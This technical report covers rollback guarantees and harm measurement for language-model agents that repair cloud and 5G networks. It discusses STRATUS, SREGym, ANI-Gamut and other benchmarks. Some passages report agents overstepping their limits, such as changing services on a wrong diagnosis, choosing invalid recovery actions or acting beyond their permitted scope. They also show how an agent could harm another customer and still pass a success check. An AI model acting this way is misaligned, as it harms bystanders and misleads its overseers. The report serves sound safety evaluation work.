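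Network engineers had a standard way to handle a missing confirmation long before language-model agents. NETCONF, a protocol for configuring network equipment, has a "confirmed commit" that puts a change into effect provisionally. *RFC 6241* (Enns, 2011) requires the device to restore its earlier configuration unless a confirmation arrives within 600 seconds, or another period that the sender chooses. The device must also do so if it reboots before then, or if the session that made the change ends early and the sender has not asked for the change to outlive it. The sender can cancel the change at any time before confirming it. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* notes that the automatic rollback also restores engineers' access to a router if a change locks them out.

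Confirmed commit is a good default for an agent that borrows capacity. If the agent crashes after taking B's 10 units, B gets them back even if nobody notices. The agent has to show that both services are healthy to keep the change, whereas without confirmed commit B's owner would have to show that something is wrong. The standard warns that on shared equipment an automatic rollback can remove changes other people have made in the meantime. It strongly suggests locking the configuration first, which makes everyone else wait to make their own changes.

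### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a group of language-model agents around rollback and stated precisely what rollback guarantees. One agent detects failures and another diagnoses them, and neither may change anything. A mitigation agent plans and carries out repairs on Kubernetes, and an undo agent reverses them. An ordinary program decides which agent runs next.

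STRATUS measures the state of the system with one severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violations + w₃ × lost nodes

Violations are breaches of service-level agreements, and lost nodes are machines that have stopped working properly. The weights are positive numbers, and the severity of a complete crash is infinite.

The mitigation agent runs each repair plan as a transaction, a series of commands that it keeps or reverses as a whole. It records the starting state, runs the commands and scores the result. If the system hasn't crashed and severity is no higher than at the start, the agent keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent restores the starting state, and the mitigation agent can try a different plan.

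Chen and colleagues call their guarantee transactional non-regression. It promises that severity, as seen between transactions, never exceeds its level when STRATUS detected the failure. They make three assumptions:

- **One writer.** Only one agent at a time can change the system, which a lock enforces.
- **Exact undo.** The undo agent restores precisely the state the transaction started from.
- **At most K commands.** No transaction is longer than K commands, which limits how long an agent holds the lock.

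They set the step limit K to 20 after trying several values. With GPT-4o, raising the limit from 3 to 10 increased the success rate across all task types from zero to about 54%, and raising it beyond 15 added little.

The proof is by induction, starting at detection, when severity is b. Suppose severity is at most b at some point between transactions. If the next agent only reads, nothing changes. If a transaction commits, the rule ensures that severity has not risen. If the transaction fails, exact undo restores the earlier state, whose severity was at most b. So severity is at most b at the next point and at every later one. The proof doesn't require the limit K.

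To undo changes, STRATUS keeps a stack, a list from which it removes the newest entry first. Each entry records a command, the object it changed and that object's earlier state. If the agent has changed the same program twice, the undo agent reverses the second change before the first, so the program returns to its original state. STRATUS refuses or replaces commands it cannot reverse. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

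*POLAR* (2026), a competing approach, objects that people can audit such a rollback only after it has run, because the undo sequence is just a record of what the agent did. This matters less for moving capacity, because the reverse of a 10-unit move is obvious in advance and a reviewer can check it along with the move.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench. These are the success rates for repairs with GPT-4o:

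| System | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, retrying without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS, one attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

STRATUS solved nine of the 13 AIOpsLab problems with undo and three without it. Without undo, a failed repair usually left the system in a state that the next attempt could not fix. Using undo made STRATUS slower and more expensive. It took about 13.5 minutes and cost $0.88 per problem, compared with under four minutes and $0.21 for the benchmark's own agent. With GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.3 as its model, STRATUS solved only three problems.

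Switching undo off made no difference on ITBench. In eight of the 18 problems, restarting the affected programs removed the fault, because the software that injected the faults didn't recognise the restarted copies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not work on real faults. The agent also noticed many of its own bad commands and corrected them on the next attempt.

The AIOpsLab result is good evidence that undo can help an agent that retries a lot, though it covers only 13 problems. It's less clear how much undo would help a different agent. Without undo, STRATUS solved fewer problems than the benchmark's simpler agent, so part of its gain from undo may come from repairing damage that its own way of working causes.

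These success rates come from 2024 models, so they are weak evidence of what current models can repair. They are also weak evidence about reallocation, because most of the AIOpsLab repairs involved problems such as wrong port numbers, missing database permissions and a faulty program file. The closest problem to a resource shortage was a service that somebody had scaled down to zero copies.

### Analysis: what the guarantee means for other customers

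The two cases in this analysis apply the published commit rule to shared capacity. They are not experiments from the paper.

Suppose an alert has a weight of 1, a violation 5 and a lost node 10. Before the repair, A has one alert and one violation, so severity is 6. The agent moves 20 units from B to A. A's p99 falls to 154 ms and its alert and violation clear, but B's p99 rises to 461 ms, so B now has one alert and one violation. Severity is still 6. The rule accepts any result that is no worse than before, so the agent commits the change.

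STRATUS would probably also stop there and report success. It ends a repair when the original alert has cleared, users' requests succeed and the system's components are healthy. A's alert has cleared, and B's requests are slow but succeed.

The score also doesn't measure how bad a violation is. If the agent moved 29 units, B's p99 would be 4.6 seconds and severity would still be 6. If B were a best-effort customer without an objective or an alert, severity would fall to 0 after either move.

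Requiring severity to fall would block the exact swap but not much else. If A had started with two alerts, the score would drop from 7 to 6 and the 20-unit move would pass. The fault lies in using one total instead of a separate account for each customer. A rule that closes this gap is to commit only if

severityᵢ after ≤ severityᵢ before, for every customer i

where severityᵢ counts only customer i's alerts, violations and lost nodes. B's severity goes from 0 to 6 in the 20-unit move, so the undo agent reverses it. The 10-unit move passes, because both customers end at 0. The proof still works if it is applied to each customer separately, so under the same assumptions no customer would end a transaction with a higher severity than it had at detection.

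The rule would forbid some repairs operators might want. After a motorway accident, it would reverse a move that gave the ambulance slice enough capacity but pushed broadband users past their latency objective. It would also stop an agent from slowing one noisy program that was harming ten others, if that breached its owner's service objective. Operators should write exceptions for such cases in advance.

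Unrelated alerts would also trigger rollbacks. If the operator has 200 customers and each has a 1% chance of a new, unrelated alert during a repair, at least one of them will get an alert 87% of the time, so the agent would undo most of its good repairs. It could check only the customers whose resources it changed, but it would then miss harm through shared caches and memory. A customer already in violation would still have little protection, because taking more capacity from it adds no new violation. Comparing each customer's latency before and after the repair would fix that but cause more false alarms.

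The other case concerns what happens during a transaction. Chen and colleagues give several examples of how severity might change:

| Repair | Before | During | At the end | Decision | Severity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emptying a faulty machine | 12 | 18 | 9 | Commit | 9 |
| Upgrading a program | 15 | 22 | 11 | Commit | 11 |
| Installing a faulty program version | 15 | 24 | 30 | Undo | 15 |

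To empty a machine, the agent closes it to new pods, evicts the pods on it and starts more copies elsewhere. The guarantee covers the 12 and the 9, which the other agents see, but not the 18, which customers experience.

With the weights above, those 6 extra points could mean that one more customer has an alert and a violation. Suppose that customer is B, and the eviction leaves it with 75 of its 100 units for three minutes. Its p99 rises towards 921 ms, and about 3,600 of its requests are late. The per-customer rule would not prevent this, because B is back to normal by the time the agent applies the rule.

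Retries can repeat such harm. STRATUS retries up to nine times, and it retried at least five times in more than 30% of the AIOpsLab problems. If each of five failed attempts made all of B's requests fail for a minute before STRATUS undid it, 21,000 requests would fail and the guarantee would still hold.

The limit of 20 commands gives B little protection, because a single command can take minutes to have its full effect. An operator could also limit how far, and for how long, any customer's severity may rise during a transaction. But when a customer reaches that limit, new copies may be seconds from starting, and undoing the repair could prolong the harm. Starting the new copies before evicting the old ones is usually better.

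### When the old settings no longer fit

Exact undo is the hardest of the three assumptions to satisfy on a live network. A saved state contains settings, while the service also depends on its load, which the agent doesn't control. Suppose the agent moves 10 units from B to A, A's load then grows from 90 to 98, and something triggers a rollback:

| Stage | A's capacity | A's load | A's mean latency | A's p99 | B's p99 |
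|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 100 | 90 | 100 ms | 461 ms | 154 ms |
| After the 10-unit move | 110 | 90 | 50 ms | 230 ms | 230 ms |
| A's load grows | 110 | 98 | 83 ms | 384 ms | 230 ms |
| After the rollback | 100 | 98 | 500 ms | 2,303 ms | 154 ms |

The rollback restores every setting but leaves A five times slower than before the repair. It adds about 55 late requests a second for A and prevents less than one a second for B.

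Whether the agent has harmed A depends on why the load grew. If the load would have grown anyway, A would have reached 500 ms even without the repair. But if users who had given up on A came back because the repair made it faster, the agent has left A worse off than if it had done nothing.

The same problem weakens the STRATUS proof, which assumes that severity stays the same when no agent changes anything. A's load can raise severity between transactions, so the guarantee is best read as a limit on the harm an agent does while everything else stays constant.

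A rollback is another reallocation, with A as the donor. The agent should run the same checks as for the original move, and may find that A needs capacity from somewhere else first. A's growth does not justify keeping B's units if B is having problems or its owner wants them back, though it may justify returning them in steps.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. The agent must have a full record of the earlier state. It must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The 10-unit move can meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third as soon as one of B's users gives up on a slow page. By this standard, hardly any reallocation between live services can be exactly reversed.

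That standard is stricter than most operators need, since there is little to restore after a page takes 230 ms instead of 154 ms. But people seem to overestimate how much they can undo. Waghmare and Sufi drafted a register of 536 tools that agents use and labelled 31 of them as exactly restorable. One of the two then reviewed 148 of the ratings, including all 31, with the help of an AI system, and only two tools ended up in that class. The review was not independent.

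In another test, somebody else edited a file after the agent had. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. A procedure that reversed only the agent's edits restored the original text and kept the other person's work when the two sets of edits were in different paragraphs, and stopped when they overlapped. An agent that moves capacity could likewise reverse only its own change, and call a person if someone else has since altered the same setting.

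The lock in STRATUS doesn't solve this, because it only controls STRATUS's own agents. Chen and colleagues say the system assumes no other writers, but shared infrastructure always has them, such as customers' autoscalers and engineers making manual changes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an open problem for compensation too, since compensating for one agent's action may require coordination with several others.

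### Effects that no setting reverses

Some effects of a reallocation outlast the settings that caused them.

| Effect | How it can happen | What is left after rollback | Possible compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped call | A phone loses its connection while switching cells | The caller has to ring again | A credit, at most |
| Missed deadline | Radio software processes a signal too late | The phone has already sent the data again | None in practice |
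| Lost session | The agent moves B, and B's users are logged out | Half-finished bookings are gone | More time to finish, if B saved the details |
| Killed program | B exceeds its reduced memory limit | Unsaved data are gone and the program starts cold | Extra capacity until it has warmed up |
| Reaction by another controller | B's autoscaler rents more machines | The machines keep running at B's owner's expense | Stopping them and refunding the cost |

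A small change can cause a much larger loss. On 29 September 2026, a routine software deployment at Microsoft cleared the stored answers that one of its AI services relied on in Sweden. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that requests to the underlying system rose to about 20 times normal. Going back to the earlier software would not by itself have replaced the lost answers. Automated health checks then restarted servers that had only lost their connections, which left fewer servers to handle requests. The service recovered after engineers changed the health check.

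A retry loop like the one that can trap B also continues after a rollback. In that case compensation has to come first, because the old capacity is enough only after the operator has discarded the queue or turned some users away.

In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) addressed the problem that users may have already seen what an undo changes. Their e-mail system logs everything users do. After an operator's mistake, it repairs the system, replays the log and tracks anything that now looks different to a user, so that it can compensate for the change. For instance, if a message someone has read disappears in the replay, the system could leave a note explaining why. STRATUS draws on this work for its undo operator, but a network has fewer ways to recover because some of what it carries, such as a phone call, can't be replayed.

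The five-plane architecture would have operators decide in advance whether they can compensate fully, partly or not at all for each action, and require explicit permission for actions they can't compensate for. For reallocation, this depends on what the donor is doing at the time. An agent can easily make up for taking 10 units from a photo-sharing service at night, but not for taking the same units while they are carrying emergency calls.

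### Fast triggers, slow triggers and the length of the window

A rollback trigger that acts at the first sign of trouble shortens the harm from a bad change, but it also reverses some good repairs. Long waits in a queue come in clusters, so a service with enough capacity can still have a bad minute. Suppose chance alone pushes B's p99 past the trigger's threshold in 2% of one-minute readings. If the readings were independent, a trigger that needs one bad reading would reverse 18% of good repairs over a ten-minute window, and one that needs two in a row would reverse less than 0.5%. Real readings are not fully independent, so the improvement would be smaller.

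Each false alarm makes A slow again. If the agent waits ten minutes before another attempt, about 4,400 of A's requests are late. Averaged over all good repairs, that is about 800 late requests per repair. Waiting for a second reading adds a minute of harm when the repair was bad. After the 20-unit move, that minute makes about 340 of B's requests late, so waiting is better unless more than two thirds of repairs are harmful. If all of B's requests are failing, the extra minute adds 4,200 failed requests, and waiting is worse once about one repair in six is harmful. These figures count A's and B's requests equally, so an operator that gives more weight to not harming B would reverse sooner.

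So it makes sense to use two triggers for each donor. One should act at once if requests fail or the queue keeps growing, and the other should wait for a second reading if the service is only slower. Neither will catch every problem in time. When B has 90 units, a burst can push it into a retry loop in little more than six seconds, before the first one-minute reading is complete, and only a check before the move can prevent that.

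The window can also be too short to include the load that reveals the harm. If the agent moves 10 units from B at three in the morning, when B's load is 40, B's p99 is 92 ms and any ten-minute window will end with a confirmation. When B's load reaches 78 the next evening, its p99 is 384 ms.

Microsoft's outage of 30 September 2026 followed this pattern. An earlier change had slowed a control system for network gateways, apparently without much effect at first. Then a temporary pause on updates expired, and many gateways restarted and requested their configurations at the same time. Customers felt the effects from 20:30. Engineers shifted traffic, which helped only briefly. At 23:55 they traced the extra processing time to the earlier change. They began the rollback at 01:15, nearly five hours after customers were first affected, and finished it at 02:15. Some gateways that lost their connections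 restored them sooner on their own, because they were built to return to their saved configuration after about 30 minutes of failed attempts.

One way to catch delayed harm is to make it appear earlier. After the 2025 outage, Tiwari and colleagues changed Azure Front Door so that servers finish processing a new configuration before reporting that they are healthy. They say this exposes an incompatible configuration within 10 seconds. Microsoft also lengthened the worldwide rollout from 5–10 minutes to about 45. To test a reallocation, an operator could briefly send one of B's servers a larger share of B's traffic and see how it performs, though this puts some of B's users at risk.

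The other way is to watch for longer, at least through B's next busy hour. But by then A's load may have reached 98, the engineer may have added 5 units and B's autoscaler may have rented machines, so the saved settings fit less well. It is sensible to let the system reverse the move automatically within the first ten minutes or so, while little else has changed. After that, it should keep measuring B and treat any return of capacity as a new reallocation with its own checks.

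## What tests of language-model agents have shown

The more often an agent's repairs go wrong, the more an operator has to rely on limits and rollback. A repair can fail to fix the slow service, or it can fix that service and harm another customer's. In the worked example, moving 20 units from service B to service A repairs A but makes B miss its objective, and a test that measures only A records a success. Most published tests of repair agents measure only the service under repair, so there is much more evidence about how often agents fix that service than about how often they harm others.

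### How often agents repair the fault

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) built 90 faults into live Kubernetes applications and had three agents diagnose and repair them. The agents were STRATUS, the research system with an undo agent, and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent tried every fault three times without other disturbances and three times amid short, unrelated ones, such as a crashing pod or a noisy neighbour.

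| Agent and model | Repaired | Diagnosed and repaired | Diagnosed and repaired, with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Thirteen of the faults were of kinds that earlier tests lacked, such as failing disks and self-sustaining overloads. Without disturbances, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 28.2% of these, and the other agents between 10% and 18%. Claude Code's score rose to 48.7% with disturbances, but with only thirteen faults, the increase is more likely due to chance than to any benefit from the disturbances.

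One of the overload problems recreates a retry loop like the one that trapped B. The software abandons a request after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times, while users send 3,000 requests a second. By the rule given earlier for such loops, the application would need capacity for 93,000 requests a second to recover from any temporary overload. In problems of this kind, the agents reliably found the fault in the application, such as the retry settings, but none connected it with the other part of the problem, a cap on the application's processor time or memory.

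Clark and colleagues say the full repair is to lift that cap and restart the application. On shared equipment, the operator may have set such a cap to protect other customers. SREGym's success check covers the fault and the system that contains it, including whether users' requests succeed. An agent could therefore lift the cap, slow down another customer's service and still pass.

SREGym doesn't score harm to others, but its records of what the agents did contain some warning signs. In one problem, a program lacked a setting it needed to send requests. STRATUS never looked at that program. It found that another program had a low memory limit, incorrectly identified this as the cause, and raised the limit. This reallocated resources to a service that didn't need them, and on a crowded machine a neighbour could have lost a pod as a result.

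Agents also repair faults they have misdiagnosed. When STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 got the diagnosis wrong in the quiet system, it still repaired the fault 62% of the time, but it took 3.8 attempts on average instead of 1.9. Each extra attempt changes a live system based on a wrong diagnosis. *Incident-Arena* (2026) reports that *R2Act*, a 2026 study by Qi and colleagues, found that agents chose an invalid recovery action in 39.5% to 62% of even the incidents they had diagnosed correctly.

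GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models probably repair more faults. In a test of diagnosis alone, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first in May with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 46%. Datadog published SREGym results for its Scout 1.0 model in October, and the makers of Devin Oncall, another commercial repair agent, have also published theirs. However, even a perfect SREGym score would not show how the repairs affected other customers.

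### Repair times when capacity runs out

Speed is the other common measure. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Automated to Autonomous*, timed how long staff, a fixed script and their agent system, HANA, took to repair three faults in a 5G core network. They report the times in whole minutes and don't say how many trials they ran or which language model HANA used.

| Fault | Staff | Script | Agent | Time the agent spent on the fix itself |
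|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable node that manages phones' access to the network | 36 min | 17 min | 5 min | 1 min |
| Too few connections allowed | 14 min | 7 min | 3 min | 1 min |
| Session capacity exhausted | 21 min | 16 min | 12 min | 10 min |

The agent cut the total time by 86% for the unreachable node but only 43% for the exhausted capacity. Nearly all the saving came from faster diagnosis. Expanding the capacity took ten minutes no matter who ordered it, so a better model would not shorten that step. Wu and colleagues don't report where the additional capacity came from or whether anyone else was using it.

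The agent's fix for the connection shortage, raising a node's limit from 100 connections to 1,000, also affects more than one machine. The change is probably harmless if the nodes at the other end can handle the extra connections, but a sudden surge of new connections overloaded AWS's internal network in December 2021.

In a separate simulation, HANA protected a surveillance camera that needed 2 megabits a second during congestion. With no intervention, the camera's upload rate fell to about 0.25 megabits a second. A script restored the rate after roughly 30 seconds. HANA predicted the congestion and reserved capacity beforehand, so the rate never dropped below 2 megabits a second.

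Wu and colleagues report no figures for the cell's other users. If there were 20 of them, each also down to 0.25 megabits a second, giving the camera another 1.75 megabits a second would take 35% of each user's remaining bandwidth. An operator might well accept that for a safety camera, but it should know how much the other users would lose.

### ANI-Gamut: what an agent can see and how it acts

An agent's tools can matter as much as its model. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's success rate rose from 11% to 61% when it received tools for observing the system but no new means of acting. That gain was in repair, and better observation would protect a donor only if the tools covered the donor too. OperAID, a 2026 test by Góes de Castro and colleagues, covers three faults in a 5G core network, which are too few for a general estimate.

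Bracciale and colleagues did the reverse in their own experiment. They held the model (which they don't name) and the observation tools fixed, and varied how the agent could act. Their emulated network has about 25 routers and hosts, and they filled it with existing customers and services that a careless change could disrupt.

The agent had one of four interfaces. The first was a raw shell that accepted any command. The second was a restricted shell that allowed only configuration commands and kept a snapshot for rollback, and the third added a block on commands known to be dangerous. The fourth was a typed interface, where the agent filled in a service request and ordinary software carried it out on all the routers, tested the result and reversed the changes if the test failed.

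| Interface | New service set up | New service, with network faults | Change to a live customer network | Runs that damaged an existing customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shell | 4 of 20 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Restricted commands | 7 of 20 | 2 of 4 | Not reported | 0 |
| Restricted commands and blocklist | 11 of 20 | 1 of 4 | Not reported | 0 |
| Typed request | Not reported | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 |

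In the change to a live network, the agent had to add two sites, move two and remove one for a customer with 25 sites. With the shell, it made about 85% of the required connections every time before running out of its 40 permitted steps. With typed requests, it finished in three steps and used about a ninth as much text. If the two interfaces were equally good, six differences all in the same direction would occur only about 3% of the time.

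This supports giving agents typed commands, at least for changes that engineers have foreseen. Much of the skill came from the software that carried out the requests, which engineers had written and tested beforehand. Bracciale and colleagues point out that agents can't use such an interface to request a change its designers left out. They also caution that the typed interface had an advantage under network faults, because using it didn't require reading the disturbed network to choose the next command.

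No run harmed an existing customer, whichever interface the agent used. Bracciale and colleagues had predicted that more structured interfaces would cause less harm, but the experiment gave no support for this because there was no harm to reduce. They attribute the lack of harm to the network's isolation, since each customer had its own routing tables and even overlapping addresses could not leak from one to another. They also observed that agents in difficulty abandoned the task instead of disrupting other customers.

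Relying on the agents' caution would be risky. An agent that gives up early harms few other customers, but it also repairs few services. A more capable or persistent agent might keep trying and run commands that the weaker one never reached. Isolation protects other customers more reliably because it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

### How little a clean record proves

A run of successes without damage limits how high the true damage rate can be. Suppose each run causes damage with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

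p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, and statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Damage rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 88 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The 20 runs without damage using the raw shell on the simpler task are consistent with a damage rate of one run in seven. The reported results total 88 runs across all interfaces and tasks, but pooling them limits the damage rate only for that particular mixture. The typed interface has only ten runs without damage, so its damage rate could be as high as 26%.

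Bracciale and colleagues set their target at about 1 damaging run in 100,000, in line with the "five nines" (99.999%) reliability that telecoms operators aim for. Showing that this target is met takes about 300,000 runs without damage. If each run took ten minutes and six copies of the network ran side by side, the test would last almost a year. A single damaging run would raise the number of runs needed to about 474,000.

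The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble the agent's later work. Three hundred thousand repairs on quiet nights would be weak evidence of how the agent would behave during a football final. Repeating each scenario also matters, because the same agent may cause damage on one attempt and none on the next. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) found this with 20 tasks designed to provoke damage. If an agent harms another customer in one out of five attempts at a repair, a single test will miss the problem 80% of the time.

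### Neighbours that are slower but still working

The damage check in ANI-Gamut would probably miss the kind of harm that reallocation causes. After the agent finishes, the check tests conditions such as whether existing services are still reachable, traffic still flows and customers' routing tables are still separate. Bracciale and colleagues state no limit on latency. B's p99 latency is 461 ms after the 20-unit move, but B answers every request, so this would not count as damage.

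The isolation that protected customers in this experiment wouldn't protect B either, because separate routing tables keep one customer's traffic out of another's network but don't divide the capacity of the links they share. The tasks also involved changing connections rather than moving capacity. The clean record is therefore encouraging about the risk of misconfiguration but provides almost no evidence about contention for capacity.

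*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a test that does measure slowness. It treats a service as healthy if its p99 is within 20% of its level before the incident and fewer than 1% of its requests fail, in three checks ten seconds apart. Over 500 trials, it measured how many previously unaffected services each method degraded:

| Method | Unaffected services degraded |
|---|---|
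| Language model acting directly | 25.6% |
| Fixed rules | 19.8% |
| Language model with typed actions | 14.2% |
| GuardedAct, which adds a trial in a sandbox | 5.2% |

Harm was common in the paper's tests, and restricting the agent to typed actions reduced it. The paper tested its own system, GuardedAct, so an independent test might find a smaller advantage. Even at a rate of 5.2%, a repair among 20 healthy services would degrade about one of them on average. The fixed rules did better than the unrestricted language model but worse than the restricted one, which suggests that the limits on the agent mattered more than whether a language model controlled the repairs.

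The 20% threshold is strict in the worked example. It allows B's p99 to rise from 154 to 184 ms, so the agent could take only 5 units. Even the 8.4-unit move that keeps both services within their objectives would count as harm. But the threshold doesn't measure lost headroom. If the agent takes 10 units at night, when B's load is 30 requests a second, B's p99 rises by only 17%, which is within the threshold. The next evening, B will miss its objective once its load passes about 71.6 requests a second, instead of 81.6.

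Other recent tests define harm by what the agent was allowed to touch. *Incident-Arena* fails any repair that reaches outside its permitted scope. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) measures the share of an agent's actions that go beyond the services in the incident or break an explicit ban. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which covers office software and other tools, similarly counts changes the user had not authorised.

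These checks would catch an agent that deletes a neighbour's database, but they would miss most contention, because an agent can slow B without acting on it. In the earlier Kubernetes example, raising A's processor request from 8 cores to 10 left B with 6 cores instead of 6.9 when both were busy. An agent that made this change would have acted only on A, the service in the incident, so its score for going out of scope would be zero.

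### Less evidence where agents have more authority

Tests of agents that can make changes are rarer and more artificial than tests of agents that only read data. Bilal and colleagues call this the capability–assurance gap. Only 28 of the 185 works in their evidence base directly evaluate a language model on network or IT operations, and 13 of those 28 evaluate a working system.

| What the system may do | Systems | Evidence from production or real operations | Evidence from controlled tests or a prototype |
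|---|---|---|---|
| Search and summarise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diagnose with tools | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Propose or make limited changes | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Act continuously without approval | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the eight read-only systems have evidence from real operations, compared with one of the five that can propose or make changes. Bilal and colleagues consider the numbers too small to estimate how common any safeguard is, and present the gap as a qualitative finding.

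Part of the gap in public evidence is to be expected, because an operator can let an agent read live data at little risk, while testing its repairs on live customers may harm them. Companies also don't publish everything they measure. But operators already use agents to make changes, and the published evidence hasn't kept up. For example, Deutsche Telekom's announcements about RAN Guardian give the number of actions the agent has taken but no figures for neighbouring cells.

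The survey's search ended on 28 August 2026, and *Incident-Arena*, *SRE-Marathon* and the GuardedAct study all appeared in the following two months. Researchers have evidently begun to measure harm, but they have not yet combined a shared bottleneck, a record of each donor's latency and enough time after the repair for lost headroom to matter.

### A test for contention harm

Such a test could be built with existing tools. It needs several services that compete for the same resources, including some that quotas don't cover, such as memory bandwidth and a network link. Of the services the agent could take resources from, one should have plenty of headroom, one should have little, and one should belong to a best-effort customer with no service-level objective for the agent to look up. One machine should look idle but be held in reserve for another service. Some scenarios should have no safe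 way to repair the fault fully, so that the right response is to do part of the job and call a person.

The simulated users have to react as real ones do, so each should wait, time out and retry according to fixed rules. If the test only replays recorded traffic, nobody will resend a request when B becomes slow, and a retry loop can't start.

The testers then run every scenario at least three times with the same traffic and the same random faults. Nobody repairs anything in the control run, the operator's existing automation responds in another, and the agent responds in the third. The control run shows what would have happened to B anyway and whether A needed help, since a traffic peak may pass without repair. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) criticises existing tools for lacking such a comparison, because without one nobody can tell whether the agent helped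 or the incident was easy.

A program outside the agent should record every customer's p99 latency, failed requests and spare capacity from before the fault until well after the repair. A single reading at the end would miss a customer whose service failed for three minutes while the agent moved that customer's pods to free resources for another.

The test should continue after A has recovered, with a burst of traffic to each donor in turn. The results for B in the worked example show why:

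| Check on B | No move | 10 units moved | 20 units moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still answers requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| p99 within 20% of its earlier level | Yes (154 ms) | No (230 ms) | No (461 ms) |
| Meets its 250 ms objective | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recovers from a ten-second burst of 105 requests a second, with one retry per request | Yes | No | No |

The 10-unit move left B less able to survive a surge, but this became visible only during the burst. The control run confirms that B would have recovered without the move.

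Measuring latency also makes each run more informative. A pass-or-fail check gives the same result whether B finishes with 20 units of headroom or 2. Testers who record latency and headroom can learn from a few pairs of runs that a certain kind of repair adds about 76 ms to B's latency, and they can spot problems before anything fails. The rule of three still applies to rare disasters. Testers can reduce the number of runs they need by searching for the worst conditions, but the resulting list of dangerous situations doesn't show how often they occur.

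A laboratory can't reproduce every hidden connection in a live network, so operators should run a version of the test there too. Because they can't replay a real incident, they can let the agent act in a random half of the eligible incidents and leave the rest to staff. Comparing the donors in the two groups would show the average harm the agent adds. For an agent that makes a hundred moves a month, a few months might be enough to detect a typical slowdown in neighbouring services. The operator already collects most of the measurements needed.
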